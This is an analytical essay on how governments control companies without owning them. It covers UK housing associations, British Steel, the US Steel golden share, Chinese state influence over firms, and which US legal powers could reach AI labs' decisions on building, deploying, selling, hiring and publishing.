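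The changes show roughly where the ONS drew the line between public and private. Associations still had to notify the regulator of sales, and the regulator could still appoint officers in limited cases, yet the ONS accepted that they were private. The state had kept its monitoring but given up most of its ratification. Around the time of the move, the government also announced that it would limit rent increases to inflation plus 1% for five years from 2020, as the regulator's committee chair noted in a letter (Ashby, 2017, *ONS reclassification of the housing association sector*). It would therefore keep a large say over the associations' main source of income while they counted as private. The case doesn't show which power mattered most, because the ONS never ranked the five and Parliament dealt with them as a package.

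### Did reclassification change anything?

The communities secretary, Clark (2015), called the reclassification "purely a statistical change" that did not nationalise the associations, and said there were no plans for new controls on their spending or borrowing. His department said it made "no difference at all" to how they ran themselves. Ashby (2015), writing to their boards for the regulator, said the associations' legal status, ownership and management were unchanged and that the government did not stand behind their debts.

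This correctly described what happened on 30 October. The ONS moved figures from one column of the accounts to another, and the national totals stayed the same. But the reply does not show that the state lacked control. The regulator had held the powers for years, and the ONS dated public control from July 2008, when the act took effect. In September 2016 the ONS looked at older laws and moved the date back to July 1996. If the earlier date is right, the state controlled the associations for nearly two decades while the statistics treated them as private, including at the time of the 2003 review. Two reviews by the same office reached opposite conclusions about the same period, which also raises a question about how reliable the test is.

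The change also created problems for the government and the associations, which built about a third of England's new homes. Once the associations were public, everything they borrowed would add to the deficit, so ministers would have had a reason to restrict that borrowing whenever they wanted to improve the public finances. Cornerstone Barristers thought the uncertainty alone discouraged investment. Johnstone (2017) reports in *ONS to reclassify housing associations as private sector bodies* that by 2017 Clark's successor, Sajid Javid, was promising "far-reaching" results from the move back. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the label made no difference, unless he meant the effect of repealing the powers.

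The repeal seems to have had an effect. The law firm Bevan Brittan recalls in *Deregulation one year on* (2018) that under the consent regime boards had seen it as their job to keep social homes in the sector, and the regulator had told them the same. Afterwards, boards had to actively consider how to use their new freedom to sell. This is the firm's impression, given without sales figures, but it fits the view that a veto shapes decisions before anyone uses it.

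The label had no automatic effect in other areas of law. Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, treated the associations' duties under EU procurement rules as separate from the ONS's decision. An association could be private in the national accounts and still have to award its contracts as a public body would.

### British Steel before nationalisation

The housing associations show that legal powers can amount to control without any change of ownership, but those were mostly powers to refuse. In the more recent case of British Steel, the state could also give orders. On 12 April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency act to keep the company's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. In *British Steel*, the minister Jones (2025) explained that the act let the government direct the company's board and workforce and order raw materials.

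The ONS classified British Steel as a public corporation from the day the act became law. It expected the decision to raise public sector net debt by about £0.6 billion and a broader measure of the state's financial liabilities by £0.9 billion. City AM's *Saving British Steel leaves taxpayers with £900m bill* noted that the company still technically belonged to Jingye, its Chinese owner.

This is an easier case than the housing associations. The act was written in general terms about steelmaking in England and Wales, but its purpose was to keep one company's plant open, and a power to direct the board is close to the definition of control. The power was enough to make British Steel public from the first day, before ministers could have built up any record of using it. The company passed into state ownership only on 16 July 2026 (Logistics Manager, *British Steel brought into public ownership*,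 2026), so it was a public corporation with a private owner for fifteen months.

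## Does a power to veto amount to control?

Ministers could tell British Steel's board what to do from the day the emergency act passed, but the US government's formal powers over US Steel are nearly all vetoes. They come from a golden share, a special share with no economic value, which US Steel issued in June 2025 when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it for nearly $15 billion. Nippon Steel owns the business and is entitled to its profits, but US Steel needs written consent from President Trump, or someone he designates, for a list of decisions.

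Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, trace golden shares to Britain in the 1980s, when the government wanted to keep some say in companies it was selling. Other European governments and Brazil have used them too, and Chinese state bodies hold comparable "special management shares" in some technology companies. The US government had never owned US Steel, but it got a golden share through its power to block foreign takeovers, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews for national security risks. President Biden used that power to block Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a second review and approved the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement that included the golden share.

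### The decisions that need consent

The full agreement is not public, but US Steel's charter lists the consent rights. The table sorts the items in the June 2025 version, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces.

| Subject | What US Steel may not do without consent | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Change its name, or amend its charter except as the agreement allows | No end date |
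| Location | Move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States | No end date |
| Investment | Reduce, waive or delay a scheduled capital investment | No end date |
| Production | Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant, apart from temporary idling and events beyond its control | 18 June 2027 |
| Production | Close, idle or sell any other production site, with the same exceptions | 18 June 2035 |
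| Production | Materially change where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |
| Acquisitions | Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Prices | Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
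| Pay | Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Foreign aid | Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and research in Japan | No end date |
| Trade | Fail to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | No end date |

Some of these vetoes are weaker than they look. Managers can nearly always argue that a change of supplier is meant to benefit the company. The price floor affects only spot sales, which, according to S&P Global (2025), made up 24% of sales in one of US Steel's main divisions and 44% in another.

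The trade item is a veto only in form. US Steel needs consent to *not* follow a recommendation, so the two departments can in effect tell it what to do. The investment item works similarly, since a company that may not reduce, waive or delay a project has to build it. But officials cannot use that item to add a project to the schedule.

Anything on the list that US Steel does without consent is void from the outset, whereas CFIUS normally enforces its agreements with fines and other remedies after a breach. According to Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025), a law firm briefing, the golden share would make the government an active shareholder able to decide important matters. The voiding rule should work well against legal acts such as a merger or a change of name. It is less useful against physical acts such as shutting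 down a furnace, because voiding the decision does not restart the furnace.

The list leaves out much of what a steelmaker decides. It doesn't cover the annual budget or the choice of chief executive, although EU merger law usually treats a veto over either as control. US Steel can also choose its products, its customers and how much to make, though it must put US citizens on its board and in key management roles. Techdirt therefore goes too far in writing that the company cannot make major strategic decisions without Trump's consent. S&P Global was also wrong to report that the share gave the government the right to close or idle plants, because the government can only refuse to let US Steel close one.

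The charter gives the consent right to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. When the Associated Press asked about this for *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), the White House contradicted the charter, replying that the share belonged to "whoever the president is". The difference may not matter much in practice, because the departments answer to the president.

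### Granite City

In early September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, retells the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision on 19 September. It promised to keep supplying the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

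*Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes this as an exercise of the veto. The *Journal* describes it as a threat that the company gave way to. The distinction matters little for measuring control, since the plant stayed open either way. But a count of formal refusals could miss the clearest case of control if the veto was only threatened.

The evidence that the government changed the outcome is unusually good. US Steel had already announced the closure to its workers, and it reversed the decision within days of the call. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the golden share. US Steel also depends on the government for protection from cheap imports, and Burritt told Congress a few months later that tariffs "must remain strong". A call from the Commerce Secretary might have had some effect even without the share.

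Blocking the closure worked as an order to keep the plant operating. Without the veto, US Steel could have run the plant, idled it, closed it or sold it. The charter ruled out everything except running it, apart from a temporary stop or an emergency. But the veto did not determine how many slabs the plant would process, for which customers or with how many shifts. If US Steel had kept one line running very slowly, the two sides would probably have argued about whether that counted as idling.

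Whether a veto amounts to control depends largely on what happens if the state and the company cannot agree. A veto over stopping an existing activity is much closer to a power to direct than a veto over starting a new one, which only leaves things as they were. For example, an owner who is forbidden to close a running plant has to keep it running. Similarly, if a government could forbid an AI lab to withdraw a model, the lab would have to keep supplying it. A government that could only forbid releases could never make the lab supply anything.

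A later event at Granite City fits this. Burritt told members of Congress in January 2026 that US Steel was restarting a blast furnace there (*Testimony of David B. Burritt*, 2026). The veto on closures could not have forced the restart, because the furnace was already out of use. Burritt said that demand for steel in general was solid. Having to keep the plant open may also have made the restart more worthwhile.

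### A designee, a director and a union contract

Lutnick made his threat before the government had filled either of the posts that came with the share. Trump filled both on 20 November 2025. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both will serve as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The letter cites a newer version of the charter than the one from June. It describes the share as a way to "ensure the company continues operating its United States-based production facilities", wording that would suit a power to direct.

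A single director can find out what the board is planning, even though he cannot outvote it. He may hear of a closure while it is still a proposal and easier to change. But the other directors may withhold proposals he might oppose, as Aghion and Tirole would expect if his interests differ enough from theirs.

Granite City seems to be the only well-documented use of the veto so far. This is only weak evidence that officials have otherwise left the company alone, because the public might never learn of a private refusal, or of a plan that managers dropped because they expected a refusal.

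The share has affected at least one negotiation in which nobody needed to use it. In 2026 US Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs were both negotiating new contracts with the United Steelworkers union. Labour experts quoted in *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reprinted by Portside, said the union started with job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. Cleveland-Cliffs has no golden share, but the experts thought the union could press it to match some of US Steel's commitments. They also expected US Steel to be more cautious about pay, because it would find it harder to cut investment in a downturn.

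The golden share does not stop US Steel from moving work to its non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. However, the contract the union reached in November 2026 commits US Steel to invest $4.5 billion in plants where the union represents the workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). The union may therefore have obtained more direct influence than the president has over the choice between union and non-union plants.

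Nippon Steel's promise to invest about $11 billion by 2028 shows another way a veto can let a government direct a company. Associated Press reports that the risk of a permanent block forced Nippon Steel to increase its investment commitments. Dufalla (2026), in *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley*, reports that in June 2026 US Steel announced up to $2.5 billion of this investment for its Mon Valley plants in Pennsylvania, including a new mill to replace one that is 87 years old. Some of that spending would probably have happened anyway. But the government used its veto over the takeover to obtain a promise to invest, and the charter now also gives it a veto over breaking that promise.

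### How common are golden shares?

Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, studied 141 companies in developed economies, all privatised and listed on a stock exchange before the end of 1996. They first looked for each company's largest shareholder with at least 10% of the votes, tracing ownership through chains of companies. If a government controlled half of one firm, and that firm held 30% of a second, they counted the government as controlling 30% of the second. At the airline Lufthansa, public authorities held 1.77% of the votes directly in 1996, but 50.7% when they included the chains.

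They then searched the prospectuses of 104 of the companies for special powers. At the end of 2000, a government was the largest shareholder in about 30% of the 141 companies. When they added companies with golden shares, the proportion under government control rose to 62.4%. A study of shareholdings alone would therefore have missed more than half of the companies that Bortolotti and Faccio counted as government-controlled. Golden shares were somewhat more common where the government was not the largest shareholder, and common-law countries relied on them more than on large shareholdings.

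The 62.4% figure depends on a broad definition, though. Bortolotti and Faccio counted as a golden share any special state power, such as appointing directors or approving large share purchases, and also several restrictions on other investors, such as limits on how many votes one holder may cast. A rule that the headquarters must stay in the country counted, and so did the French state's much more powerful share in the defence company Thomson-CSF, which let a government representative veto any board decision.

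Their figures allow a narrower count. In 2000 a government was the largest shareholder in 42 companies, and 46 others had a golden share, for a total of 88 out of 141. Only about 32 of the 46 gave the state special powers, and leaving out the rest reduces the total to 74, or about 52%. Even that is generous as a measure of control, because a state that can only veto the purchase of a large stake has a say in who owns the company but not in what it does. The count may also miss some golden shares, because Bortolotti and Faccio assumed that the 37 companies without a prospectus had none.

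### The EU Court's rulings

Many of the European shares in that sample did not last. Cooley and colleagues note that governments used them less after the EU's Court of Justice found several of them illegal. The Court had to decide whether the shares unjustifiably discouraged investors from other member states, in breach of the EU's rules on the free movement of capital. Although it was not measuring control, its reasons are useful for judging how much power a veto gives.

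*Commission v France*, one of three cases the Court decided on the same day in June 2002, concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval to raise their holdings above certain thresholds, the lowest being a tenth of the shares or votes, and the state could oppose the sale of important subsidiaries. The Court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing oil supplies in a crisis. It still ruled against France because investors could not tell precisely from the rules when the minister would refuse approval.

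In *Commission v Belgium*, the Court upheld the state's golden shares in a pipeline company and the gas supplier Distrigaz. The shares let a minister oppose the sale of strategic assets such as pipelines, or a change in their use. The companies had to notify the minister but did not need approval in advance. The minister could object only to protect the national energy supply, within a strict time limit and with stated reasons that a court could review. The Court considered this proportionate.

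*Commission v Portugal* was the easiest of the three cases. Portugal had capped foreign holdings in some privatised companies and required the finance minister's approval for stakes above 10%. The cap openly discriminated against foreigners, and the Court held that the government's economic policy aims could not justify the approval rule.

The best-known later case, *Commission v Germany* (2007), concerned a special law on Volkswagen that capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required a majority of more than 80% for major resolutions that needed 75% at other German companies. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20%, so it could block these resolutions alone, while the cap stopped anyone else from gaining more votes. The law also let Lower Saxony and the federal government each appoint two members of the supervisory board while they held shares. The Court ruled against the appointment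 rights and the combination of the cap and the 80% rule. Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule, and in 2013 the Court held that this was enough to comply with the 2007 judgment.

A lawful veto can still be strong, since pipelines are central to a gas company. But the conditions that made Belgium's veto lawful also limited what a minister could do with it. If he has to give reasons connected to the gas supply, he cannot easily demand a new office in his home town in return for consent. An official who may refuse for any reason can ask for whatever the company would give up to get consent, so the more discretion the holder of a veto has, the more easily he can use it to direct the company.

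EU law does not apply to US Steel's golden share, but the share compares poorly with what EU law requires. The charter is fairly precise about which decisions need consent, but its consent clause sets no grounds for refusal. *Tools of Statecraft* adds that courts cannot review the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security, and that the terms of the resulting agreement would be hard to challenge. The commentary treats this solid legal footing as an advantage of the share. It probably also makes the veto more powerful, because US Steel has less reason to expect a court to help.

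### When vetoes add up to direction

Commentators disagree about how significant the US Steel share is. Trump said it gave him "total control" over the relevant business decisions, according to the Atlantic Council's introduction to an analysis by Sarah Bauerle Danzman. Cooley and colleagues warn that CFIUS could use such shares to "effectively nationalize" businesses. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that the terms were not very different from what CFIUS often requires. Cravath agrees that CFIUS has often asked for vetoes over plant closures, but considers the direct right to appoint a director and vetoes over such a broad range of activities new.

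The argument against counting a veto as control is that its holder cannot use it to set strategy. If officials think US Steel should make more steel for electric cars, nothing in the charter lets them require it.

This is true, but it overlooks how managers choose their proposals. Suppose a plant runs at 80% of capacity and its owner wants to cut that to 20%. Officials with a veto would prefer 60%, and dislike too much output as much as too little. A veto would leave the plant at 80%, so they will accept any level at least as close to 60% as that, which means anything from 40% to 80%. An owner who knows this will propose 40%, or slightly more, and the officials will agree. Their veto power has doubled output from the level the owner wanted, although the record contains no veto.

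If the officials want 100%, however, they can refuse every cut and still get only 80%. To get more, they would have to offer something in return or threaten to refuse something else the company needed. A veto can hold a company to what it is already doing or make it propose a compromise, but it cannot by itself make the company do more than it already does. Holding several vetoes makes each one harder to get around. For example, US Steel cannot avoid the ban on closing a plant by selling the plant, and it would need consent to amend the charter.

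A practical way to measure a set of vetoes is to assume the holder refuses every request and list what the company would then have to do. US Steel would have to keep its name and its Pittsburgh headquarters, run its plants, complete the scheduled investments and follow the government's recommendations on trade. It could not buy a competitor of any size. It would still decide what to make, how much, for whom and under which managers. The government therefore has something close to a power to direct whether the plants stay open, but very little power over what they produce. From 18 June 2027, US Steel can close Granite City without the government's consent, unless a newer charter or agreement extends the date.

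## How much does ownership reveal about state control in China?

Much of the Chinese state's power over private companies does not depend on how many shares it holds and appears in no company document, whereas US Steel's charter lists the decisions that need the US president's consent. In *Beyond Ownership*, Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argued that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones. In their account, large state-owned and private firms alike have privileged positions in their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out government policy. They argued that ownership reveals little about a firm's relationship with the state, though they did not claim it was irrelevant.

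### State-owned firms that disobey

It can be hard to tell even which firms the state owns. In 2012 the largest shareholder of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE was a holding company with 30.76%. Two state-owned enterprises held 51% of the holding company, and a private firm belonging to ZTE's founder and others held the rest. Bortolotti and Faccio, who traced such ownership chains, would have counted ZTE as government-controlled. But under what became known as the ZTE model, the state shareholders agreed by contract to let the private ones manage the business, as long as the state received a minimum return.

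Full ownership did not guarantee obedience either. In March 2010 Central SASAC, the commission that supervises the largest state firms, ordered 78 of them to leave property development, which was not their main business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded. Central SASAC also planned to put about two dozen smaller firms into a new holding company, but a year after it opened, the company had acquired only one of them.

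These failures are more informative than a lack of intervention, because the owner stated what it wanted and did not get it. But they do not prove that the state lacked the means, since the Party and Central SASAC appoint the senior executives and could have replaced them. The European Commission relied partly on those powers when it decided that the nuclear company CGN was not independent of the state.

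Milhaupt and Zheng found that when the government did change what its firms were doing, it usually acted as a regulator. In 2013, for example, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which regulates prices, warned the state-owned liquor makers Maotai and Wuliangye that their minimum resale prices broke competition law, and both dropped the policy. The government could have given the same warning to a private distiller.

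### Private firms that comply

Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founder or controller of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms, and of eight of its ten largest internet companies, belonged or had belonged to a party-state body such as a people's congress. Subsidies to private firms were also large. The carmaker Geely received $141 million in 2011, equal to more than half its net profit.

This shows closeness rather than control. The powers of these bodies are largely symbolic, as Milhaupt and Zheng acknowledge, and the count includes people who had already left. It also covers only the largest firms, so it doesn't measure how many smaller firms lacked such connections.

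Two of their other cases are better evidence of control. In 2010 the NDRC wanted to hold down food prices but had no legal power to set the price of cooking oil. It called in executives of the main producers for "interviews", a common practice among Chinese regulators, and at one interview ordered a four-month price freeze. The producers complied. In Shandong province, the private steelmaker Rizhao was doing well when the provincial government drew up a plan to restructure the industry. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, objected repeatedly and moved 30% of its assets into a Hong Kong-listed company. The state-owned Shandong Steel still acquired 67% of Rizhao in 2009.

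Milhaupt and Zheng explain both halves of their argument with what they call "capture". Firms get cheap credit, protection from competitors and other advantages by aligning with political leaders' goals. A company that wants to grow therefore has good reason to follow government policy, whether it is state-owned or private. This makes control hard to measure, because a company that follows a policy to get a loan looks much like one that follows it out of fear.

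Other scholars give the market or ownership more weight. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in 2014 that private firms and competition, rather than state direction, drove most of China's growth. Milhaupt himself later found, with Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin, that most listed state-owned firms wrote a role for the Party into their charters after a Party campaign that began in 2015, while few private firms did. Ownership therefore still predicts fairly well how much formal power the Party has inside a company, but it predicts less well whether the company will do what an official asks.

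### Party committees, small stakes and licences

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide for its activities. In a state-owned firm, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Its formal role in a private firm is narrower: it oversees compliance with the law and promotes Party policy among the staff, but has no general right to approve the budget or dismiss the chief executive. It can still tell officials what the company is planning, and it has more influence if its secretary is also a senior manager. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the committee lets the Party monitor the company's decisions but not ratify them.

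With special management shares, a state-backed fund buys around 1% of a company, often a subsidiary that runs an online platform in China, and receives rights far beyond those of an ordinary 1% holder. According to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), these rights can include vetoes over the direction of investment and executive appointments. In 2021, a state-backed company took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

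Like the government's director at US Steel, that director can learn of plans early and object to them but cannot outvote the board. However, Cheng and Lim report that the fund with small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An objection from such a fund's director is hard to ignore when the same agency can act against the company's apps. If the fund does have a veto over senior managers, EU merger law would usually treat it as controlling the subsidiary, though not necessarily the parent.

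The state also buys ordinary minority stakes. Cheng and Lim collected figures for 15 companies that the government had named "AI National Champions". The state held no shares in ten of them, and the average across all 15 was 6.17%. The highest figure was 41.6%, at the surveillance company Hikvision. (Their text is inconsistent here: it says the state held shares in only three of the companies and calls Hikvision majority state-owned, which their own table contradicts.)

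By 2021, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Mobile held about 12% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Under the investment agreement, iFlytek created a strategy committee to advise its board on major investments and research priorities, and the subsidiary nominated at least one member. The subsidiary also agreed not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a state investor with a 5.29% stake sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported that it adopted all the members' suggestions in 2024. This does not establish how much influence he had, because it does not show which suggestions were his or whether anyone disagreed.

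Licensing lets officials grant or refuse something a company wants. In 2022 the city of Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. Informal guidance often depends on powers like these. When an official without legal authority over a price asks a company to freeze it, the company has to consider what else the government could grant or refuse. US Steel probably had to consider the same thing when Lutnick called.

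### What firms can get from the state

Cheng and Lim describe Chinese AI companies and the state as needing each other, and reject the common view that the companies are instruments of a central plan. Local officials' careers depend partly on economic results, so cities and provinces compete for AI firms by offering subsidies, permits and loose enforcement. A company that can choose between provinces therefore has some bargaining power over each of them. The online retailer JD.com signed an agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015 and began testing delivery drones across the province in 2017, before formal national approval.

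Executives also try to influence the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose laws favourable to self-driving cars, and Tencent's Pony Ma submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Milhaupt and Zheng counted posts like these as signs of closeness to the state. But the company and the state can each use a seat to influence the other, so we cannot tell from the number of seats which has more influence. The proposals are also weak evidence of the companies' power unless the government adopted them because of who made them.

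For their third argument, Cheng and Lim examined government contracts and found that they restricted Chinese AI companies' use of state surveillance data. Some researchers had suggested that the companies benefit from this data. One contract required the facial-recognition company Yitu to hand over custom source code to the railway police, keep no copy and delete the data. These restrictions correct the idea that the state freely shares its data with favoured firms. They are weaker evidence of the companies' autonomy, because they show that the state had strong bargaining power as a customer.

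Cheng and Lim's account is convincing on everyday business and on relations with local governments, but it does not show that a company could refuse a demand from the central government. They also acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence. Their paper appeared in September 2025, before Beijing tightened its rules on AI exports and foreign investment.

### Approval to release and export models

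Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This gives the state official power over when companies deploy these services. The rules cover public services in China, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without registering.

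A separate and much newer rule on registration for export took effect on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). On the same day, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report.

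Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. The post is not an official decision, and the two companies did not immediately comment. According to the post, as summarised in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft would bar companies from exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". It also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten.

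The draft leaves foreign users free to reach Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that officials want more oversight when a company transfers the model itself or runs it on servers abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot was in early talks to offer K3 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud services for up to 30% of the revenue. If the draft becomes law, Moonshot would probably need approval for a similar deal involving a future model as large as K3, but not for selling access from its own servers in China.

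China's proposed revision of its export controls would give the state a veto over what some labs publish and how they sell abroad, though Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not directed at any particular country. The ministries invited public comments until 15 November.

### Staff, chips and foreign buyers

The evidence on travel restrictions is weaker. Bloomberg reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that since the start of the year China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, adds that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips. If the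 report is right, the state can restrict a lab's most valuable staff without ordering the company to do anything. The state would not be choosing whom the lab hires, but ambitious researchers might leave China earlier in their careers to avoid the restrictions.

Chinese rules in force since 1 June 2026 allow national security reviews of overseas investments and transfers, including sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A Chinese lab opening a research office abroad might therefore need approval for the staff and knowledge it sent.

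Official acts and press reports also differ on chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, but did not announce a ban on buying it. That September the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Such an instruction would affect what a lab can build by limiting the chips its engineers could use to train models. It may not apply to chips used abroad. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

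In the clearest reported intervention, the Chinese government made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Bloomberg, which reported the reversal, said the government also moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. Chinese labs can still raise money at home. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026. A veto over a sale is an ordinary protection for an investor, but a government with that veto can determine who owns a start-up that needs foreign money or customers, and where it can grow.

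## Which decisions would a state have to hold to control an AI lab?

China's rules on registering and exporting AI models each cover one kind of decision, and American law is no more unified. No US statute lets the government run an AI lab, so officials would have to use older powers, most of which Congress wrote for steel, medicines, weapons or patents. Some of these powers can make a company act, some can stop it, and some can only delay it. The table divides each of the five decisions into smaller choices and lists the main federal powers over it.

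| Decision | Choices it contains | Main federal powers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Which abilities to train for, with how much computing power, and with which safeguards | Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act | Directs the supply of existing products; doubtful for new ones |
| When to deploy | When staff can use a model, when customers can, and when to withdraw it | No general approval law, only a voluntary review | Delays, if the lab agrees |
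| Whom to sell to | Which countries and customers, on what terms, and who comes first | Export licensing | Vetoes foreign sales |
| Whom to hire | Who runs the lab, who does the research, and who works on which project | Security clearances, export rules on foreign staff, rules on foreign ownership | Vetoes a person's access to particular work |
| What to publish | Papers, safety findings, code and model weights | Patent secrecy orders, restricted nuclear data, export licensing | Vetoes, within constitutional limits |

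### What to build

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) comes closest to giving the state a power to direct a company. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the Act's first title. The president can make a company fill defence orders ahead of its other work, which the government does regularly, including for software. He can also make a capable company accept such orders, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires.

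Suppose a lab uses half its computing power to train models and half to serve customers, and the government orders access to a model that will take up a fifth of the total. The lab has to free that fifth, but it can choose whether to take it from training or from serving customers. Officials could decide which training runs went ahead only if they had the power to allocate. The government used that power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and it could in principle ration chips or data centres too. But it has barely used the power since, according to research by the former judge James Baker that Rozenshtein cites.

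It is also unclear whether the act covers products that a company does not make. Some federal agencies think it does, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Under rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), a supplier can normally reject an order for "an item not supplied", unless Commerce directs otherwise.

This became a practical question in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The administration apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare. If the government wants an existing model without the contract terms that limit its military use, it can argue that it is only changing the terms of sale. If it wants the lab to retrain the model to remove its refusals, the result looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly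 favours the government in the first case. He expects the government to have more difficulty in the second, which also raises the unsettled question of whether training a model is protected speech.

The nearest precedent for ordering a new product is from April 2020, when the health department used the DPA to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which did not normally make them. General Motors had already begun preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm, so no court had to decide whether the government could force an unwilling carmaker to do it. Apple refused to help the FBI unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, and in one case a magistrate judge in New York denied the government's request. But the FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies, so an AI lab could not count on the same result.

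The act may soon lapse. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that it would expire in December, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft stopgap bill, *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), gives the date as 11 December. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. Congress revived it both times.

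A House bill would renew the act for five years but limit the priority powers to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit might not restrain a determined president much, because the president declares national emergencies.

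### When to deploy

American law does not generally require companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 asks labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. On paper, the order can only delay a release, and only if the lab cooperates. In practice, the government has influenced releases enough that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system.

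A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems after their release if it considers them capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

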